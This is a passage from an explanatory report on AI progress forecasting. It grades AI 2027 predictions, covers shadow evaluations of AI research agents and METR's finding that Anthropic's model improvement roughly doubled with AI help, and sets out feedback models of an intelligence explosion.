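| OpenAI valued at $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | By October 2025 | Too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Longest 50% horizon, February 2026 (METR's trend since 2019) | About 3.5 hours | About 12 hours | Too slow |

The 65% depends on how the project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the project averaged over categories to keep computing power from dominating the result. A plain average over predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

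The grade for time horizons depends even more on the choice of comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph that the project published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model in which automated coding arrives when the scenario said it would.

Uplift from AI help also fell short of the forecast, mainly because the AI Futures Project had started from too high a figure. The project published its scenario before METR released a trial in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The project now thinks that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

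In the scenario, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes place within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later events have raised the grade. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading, and valuation was about on track.

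*AI 2027* was a story as well as a forecast, but its dates were meant seriously. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years turned out remarkably accurate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but it placed some events too late. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and both happened in late 2022.

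Other forecasters also erred in both directions. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls panels of experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

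Some of the boldest predictions for 2025 failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single person that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 2025. None did. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, and the institute that awards the prizes said the problem appeared to be settled, though it had not finished its evaluation. McLau was wrong about the year and the model, but AI may have solved one of the problems within nine months of his deadline.

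Forecasters who extended the average pace since 2019 predicted too little progress, and those who expected faster-than-exponential growth early on predicted too much. Up to early 2026, the horizon data lay between the two and fitted an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time than the average since 2019. This is only limited support for such a curve, because most of these forecasts cover the same year and the same few companies. If reinforcement learning made 2025 unusual, it affected all of them.

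Accurate benchmark forecasts would not be enough to predict the date of automation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect both rapid benchmark gains and late automation if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter.

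### Tasks with a clear answer, and research

METR and other evaluators need tasks that a computer can mark, so they favour tasks with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. AI research includes many such tasks. For example, an agent asked to make a training run faster without making the resulting model worse can try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise the score. Agents already outperform human experts on some of these tasks. But researchers must also choose a question worth asking, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognise when an approach has failed.

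Developers have tried to test these abilities by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted a few. But reviewing is inconsistent: when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if for a top conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

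They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credit, and full web access. Both papers failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the tabular-data paper scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

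The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics and one software fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

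The trouble began when the early hypotheses ran into difficulties. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The tabular-data agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. With about 110 hours left, it started writing a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had sought could not exist. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

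The agents also had AI reviewers. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of the agents' own reviews, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could start again with a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the software around the model had caused the first attempt to fail. The new agent improved on that attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate properly or writing the paper. Like the first attempt, it produced nothing new of substance.

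Two papers and five runs, pilots included, are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The human authors had also spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. The comparison therefore shows that agents given six days fall short of a finished conference paper, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with a person given six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design. However, the agents left much of their time and money unused, and the reviewers complained mainly about judgement, which a larger budget would not obviously have improved.

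The strongest models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off had produced worse papers, so the quality of the papers depends partly on the model's capability. But Anthropic judged that the later Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

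The gap could close quickly if AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, because a developer could then use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning and train agents to produce better research. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers were that reliable, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

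Two projects can reveal how agents fail, but forecasters need many real tasks over many months to measure how quickly agents are improving. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing data on how often its agents succeed at work from its own researchers, sorted by how long the work would take a person. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period. In November *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compared these results with the benchmark trends.

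Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the real horizons more than 100-fold.

Part of the difference comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times professionals who are often new to the particular problem, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could do the same work up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore count as one hour inside OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, messiness and other factors would account for the remaining three- to fourfold gap.

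Faulty tasks can account for some of what remains. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and sometimes the agent's tools break. These faults have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must complete 89% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. This halves the 80% horizon on the logistic curve that METR uses, with a steepness of 1. The horizon falls to a quarter of its original length if 15% of requests are impossible, and to zero if 20% are. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment for such failures, and he finds that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

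The gap is also smaller at lower success rates. In October, OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. That is about an eighth of the 16 hours that METR could still measure for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, though both the models and the tasks differ.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If the gap is growing, the trend line has the wrong slope for research as well as the wrong level. But at one doubling every four months, the trend predicts only one doubling in that time, and a few months of noisy data are weak evidence about the long-run rate.

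The mix of tasks was probably changing as well. As agents improve, researchers give them work they would earlier have done themselves, and Li and colleagues note that OpenAI reported its staff delegating more complex tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length are harder for an agent when the problem is ill-defined. An agent could improve steadily while its success rate on the tasks people give it stays flat. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would have to run its newer agents on the tasks it gave to older ones. The objection that newer models might do better is weaker here than against the shadow evaluations, because the October figures describe agents that OpenAI's researchers were using at the time.

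The forecast date depends heavily on whether the gap is constant or growing. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from the benchmark estimate of nearly nine hours in October 2026, it reaches a working year in spring 2029. If it starts from 16 minutes instead, it gets there in early 2031. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so it delays the date by 20 months however far away the threshold is. If the gap grows because the horizon on real work doubles only every eight months, that horizon reaches a working year in 2035.

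Those later dates assume that automated research has to include the messy work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on raising well-defined scores. If most progress comes from raising scores, a few people could supply the judgement while agents did nearly everything else, and AI research could speed up long before an agent writes a paper that reviewers would accept.

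## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR judged that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. The judgement, published on 5 November, followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It is the most direct evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but readers can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

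### How METR investigated Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and met frequently with two of its researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

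Anthropic also gave METR data that developers normally keep secret. According to the assessment, as quoted by thezvi, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and headcount. METR could also see which staff Anthropic credited with which progress, how much code they produced, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

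METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In return for access to Anthropic's data, METR let the company redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

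### Where the factor of two comes from

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its models improved about as much on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two years.

That interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement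 to most of the METR staff who worked on the project, and NDTV mentions disagreements within the team.

The estimate depends partly on which models METR counts. Anthropic had trained several models that it had not released, including three code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model) had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Those models make it hard to argue, as one could from released models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. However, outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

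A slow baseline period would also inflate METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The baseline also includes months before reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI found that those models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. If half of the baseline period followed the old trend and half the new one, the average pace would be 1.5 to 2 times the old one. A company that stayed on the new trend after October 2025 would then seem to have accelerated by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The switch to reasoning models could therefore account for part of METR's estimate, though probably not all of it.

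When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own models would be the better guide to its progress.

The index has weaknesses that affect every version of the estimate. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that most of its benchmarks are too easy for the strongest models, and that a different reasonable selection could raise or lower those models' scores. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says the AECI could therefore overstate real improvement, but that its growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

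### How much of it comes from AI?

A developer can speed up progress without help from AI by increasing its training compute faster than before. For example, if all of a company's gains came from multiplying its training compute by four every year, and each fourfold increase added the same number of points, the company would have to multiply its compute by sixteen every year to double its pace. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster scaling did not cause the acceleration. The research may still have needed extra chips, because the agents that help with it also need computing power to run.

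METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because discoveries get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both. METR now thinks AI labour has grown that fast and guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

This makes it possible to estimate the progress multiplier, which is Anthropic's pace of model improvement divided by what the pace would be without AI help. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the multiplier is about 1.2 if the pace is 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it has tripled.

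The 80% figure describes October 2026, while the measured 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic attributed the rise in its index at Claude Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers. If the old pace was 14 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be 26.6 points, or 12.6 extra. A single human discovery worth five points would then explain about two-fifths of the extra progress that year and contribute nothing the next year.

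There is also a delay in the other direction, because a new model's score reflects the research that went into building it, which people did with the help of older models. Any help Model 4 gives Anthropic's researchers will show up in the scores of its successors.

So far, AI mostly assists researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work plays a smaller part, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

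METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. It considered the supply of better algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant one. METR concluded from this and the absence of strongly diminishing returns that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It has little confidence in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Evidence from a company where people still direct most of the research would also be unlikely to reveal a limit that appears only once AI systems do nearly all of it.

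### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a public account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

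The public version contains the index result, METR's judgements and a summary of what staff told it. METR had to leave out much of the evidence behind those judgements, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't examine the case for attributing Anthropic's speedup mostly to AI, which is the step that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The newsletter thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit them together.

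The public and private versions of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, also described the speed-up differently. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. It added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two, although it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

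The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because companies attach safety commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy as meaning that AI had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

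### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR measured. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In October, users of the best internal model claimed a roughly twelvefold productivity gain, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

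| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR measured | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| March | Output per person, according to staff | About 4 |
| April to June | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| August | Speed of research, private risk report | Just under 2 |
| September | Speed-up, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| October | Productivity per person, according to staff | About 12 |
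| October | Growth of AECI scores, METR | 1.9 |

Some of the difference may be misjudgement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that reasonably informed employees who had considered the question in detail put the speed-up of their labour closer to 1.5 times than to 4 times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions.

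METR had reason to be wary of such answers, because it had tested developers' judgement in a randomised trial in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but AI had actually increased their working time by 19%.

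The trial provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026, which can work alone for hours. METR's February 2026 progress report covers new data on how AI accelerates software developers. METR's *Notes* also lists an attempt by Amy Deng to find an upper limit on productivity gains without a trial. She used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

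The trial's lasting result is how far the developers misjudged their speed. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their true productivity gain would be about eightfold instead of twelvefold. This is still four times the acceleration in the company's benchmark scores, so an error of that size can't explain most of the gap between the reported gain and the benchmark acceleration.

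Much of the rest probably comes from what people do with the extra capacity. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic describes such long-deferred cleanup as work that wouldn't have happened without AI. The fixes count as an enormous gain in output, but they may do little to produce a better model.

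Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer productivity from the amount of code engineers produce instead of from people's impressions. Anthropic had reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

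A simple economic model shows why eight times the code is worth much less than eight times the research. Let

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where s is the share of a researcher's time that went into coding before AI. If s is one third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles total output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If s is one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8. Worse code lowers both figures. METR found in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If only half of all the code that Anthropic now merges were useful, so that the increase was fourfold, the two gains would shrink to 1.6 and 2.

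Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' output does if training compute and the number of experiments don't grow with that output. Staff could therefore be, in some real sense, several times as productive even if measured progress is only about twice as fast.

### What Anthropic has automated

The same June report contains measurements that don't depend on employees' self-assessments. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.

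Anthropic also gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it is the kind of research agents were already good at.

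Another experiment came closer to a whole research project. Anthropic asked a team of agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

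The company has less evidence that Claude can choose a research direction. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This shows improvement from one model to the next on the skill that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. It doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments at which the person had chosen badly.

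In September Anthropic combined its evidence into an automation index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

The index measures who does the work, so it can't be read as a speed. If the 26% took no human time and the rest continued at its old pace, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. For research to be twice as fast, Claude must also speed people up on much of the work they still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that assistance matters more than autonomy.

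### Outside Anthropic

A doubling at one company doesn't establish a doubling across the industry. But the slow improvement Naam found on OpenAI's internal tasks doesn't contradict METR's result. Success rates on those tasks measure the agents' ability, and only indirectly the speed of the company's research. The tasks are also often messier than the well-specified ones to which METR's factor of two applies, and the companies may differ in how much they have gained from AI.

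METR also ran its own tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, asking whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access for testing and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but its effect on a company also depends on how staff use it and what else limits their work.

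Discovery rates offer another way to check whether AI is speeding up research, without relying on benchmarks or staff surveys. If it is, people should find more security flaws, mathematical results and better algorithms per year. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of all three to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records are seriously incomplete for AI research itself, because companies keep their most valuable algorithms secret. Discoveries also increase when more people look for them, even if their tools haven't improved. METR faced a similar problem in April with the public training competition, where it had to separate agents' contributions from people's before it could assess AI's effect.

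### What forecasters had expected

In spring 2026 it was still unclear whether AI progress had started to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A change in the mix of companies can produce this pattern even if no single company speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

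According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Many forecasters moved their dates forward after the assessment. If Greenblatt meant a progress multiplier, METR's central estimate of the acceleration, with 80% of it due to AI, gives about 1.7, well above his range. The low end that METR still considers plausible gives about 1.2, which is within his range.

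## When would automated research keep accelerating itself?

Even if AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could stay there or fall back. That depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. The economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for long-run growth includes both effects, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

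### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of the software, in the sense of algorithmic efficiency, and L the amount of research labour. Then

rate of improvement in A = c × A^(1 − β) × L^λ,

where c is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage gain halves whenever A doubles. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they work only 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate each other's work.

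While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress keeps accelerating without any new chips or people. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research.

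The ratio can also be calculated directly from growth rates. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines r so that if inputs grow at g%, outputs grow at g × r%. Its example of r above 1 is past human population growth, the feedback behind von Foerster's failed forecast. The population took 660 years to double from 400 million, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years.

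Suppose that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. Its growth rate is then ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. The solution of the equation is

A(t) = A(0) × (1 − 1.1 × (λ − β) × t)^(−1/(λ − β)),

which becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after 1 / (1.1 × (λ − β)) years.

| λ − β | Improvement after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Becomes infinite |
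|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5-fold | 18-fold | 38,000-fold | After about 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 3.2-fold | 12-fold | 330-fold | After about 9 years |
| 0 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Never |
| −0.1 | 2.8-fold | 7-fold | 38-fold | Never |

After one year the four cases are hard to tell apart, although two of them lead to an explosion. When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and when it is −0.1, each takes 7% more time. A forecaster would need precise measurements over several doublings to distinguish them.

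The table assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace people had reached. If automation immediately multiplies that pace by ten, everything happens in a tenth of the time, and the two divergences come after about 5.5 and 11 months. The date therefore depends as much on the size of the first jump as on λ − β.

### What the date of divergence means

Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before the date of divergence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to singularities in physics, which often mark the point where a model fails and an effect it left out becomes dominant.

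One such effect is a ceiling on how good the software can get. In the first case in the table, the software reaches a ceiling of a thousand times its starting level after 3.4 years, more than a year before the divergence. It would reach a ceiling of ten billion times its starting level only about two and a half weeks before the divergence. The date of divergence is therefore a reasonable estimate of when the software would reach a very high ceiling, if nothing else intervenes first. Ord lists several ceilings that could be much lower, including those set by the best performance neural networks can achieve with a given amount of computing power and by a lack of training data in some fields.

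The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. The variable A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers a developer can run, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How large are the returns to research?

Li and colleagues report Chan and colleagues' central estimates as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. If efficiency initially tripled each year, the model would diverge after 2.3 years. But one estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90% interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09, a range that includes values at which progress would fade and values at which it would explode.

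The estimate of λ is also odd, because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Growth economists usually assume that it less than doubles output. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72 and the divergence comes after 3.3 years instead of 2.3. A forecaster who knows r can therefore tell whether the model explodes, but also needs λ or β to tell when.

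Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more simply, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, which works if both have grown steadily. For efficiency, they use a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of three each year. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues round both to threefold, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the threshold.

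Other estimates of efficiency gains imply much lower or much higher values of r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated annual gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models in the first and largest stage of training. For all of training, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year, and Ho, in a 2026 article for Epoch AI, estimated tenfold. If research inputs triple every year, these figures correspond to an r of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1, respectively.

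Estimates of r differ so much partly because researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They calculate it as the part of the improvement in models that extra training compute does not explain, so errors in the compute figures cause errors in r. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

Estimates of research inputs are no more reliable. Headcounts include people who do no research, and outsiders don't know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't speeding up to match, r is lower than these estimates suggest. Past data also come from years when staff and chips grew together, so researchers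 can't infer from them what labour would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought is more confident that the returns are high. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, it judges that they are probably high enough for AI to make at least three years' worth of progress before progress slows back down. For AI to make ten years of progress in one year, the returns would have to stay favourable until the software approached its limits, and those limits would have to be more than ten billion times today's efficiency. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold.

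### A large speed-up with r below 1

Even if r is below 1, AI could make years of progress in months, because automation speeds up research before any feedback occurs. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt. According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post apparently written by an AI system, Greenblatt's model produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with r set to 0.7 and no growth in computing power.

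The simple model gives similar numbers. If β is 1, λ is 0.7 and automation initially multiplies the pace of research by ten, the first year brings 4.4 years of progress at the old rate, the second 1.7 and the third 1.1. After 2.7 years, the pace is back to its pre-automation level. Matching Greenblatt's 3.5 years of progress in the first year requires an initial speedup of about 6.6-fold.

In this example the first three years of progress take about six months, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. The most explosive case in the table above, which has no initial jump, makes only 1.1 years of progress in its first year. Progress after automation could therefore be fast even if r is below 1.

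The speed-up need not fade if the supply of chips keeps growing, as Forethought's calculator assumes. The number of AI researchers then grows for two reasons, more chips and more efficient software. With r at 0.7, software efficiency settles at a growth rate g that satisfies

g = 0.7 × (g + growth rate of chips),

so it grows 2.3 times as fast as the stock of chips. Before automation it grew only 0.7 times as fast as research labour. If chips now grow at the rate labour did then, software progress is permanently 3.3 times as fast.

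AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to estimate how large the first jump in research speed would be. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of an ordinary AI company's working time, a fifth of its workforce and less able staff. AI Futures Project guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp's total progress. It then imagines an automated company with 50 times as much working time as the ordinary one, 50 times as many workers, and only world-class staff. If losing so much labour would slow research at least tenfold, gaining even more should speed it up by a comparable factor.

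The second step is weaker than the first. Adding researchers probably helps a company less than removing them hurts it, because once there are far too many they have to wait for chips, whereas having too few leaves chips idle. Forethought itself gives a lower estimate, and considers initial speed-ups of more than threefold likely.

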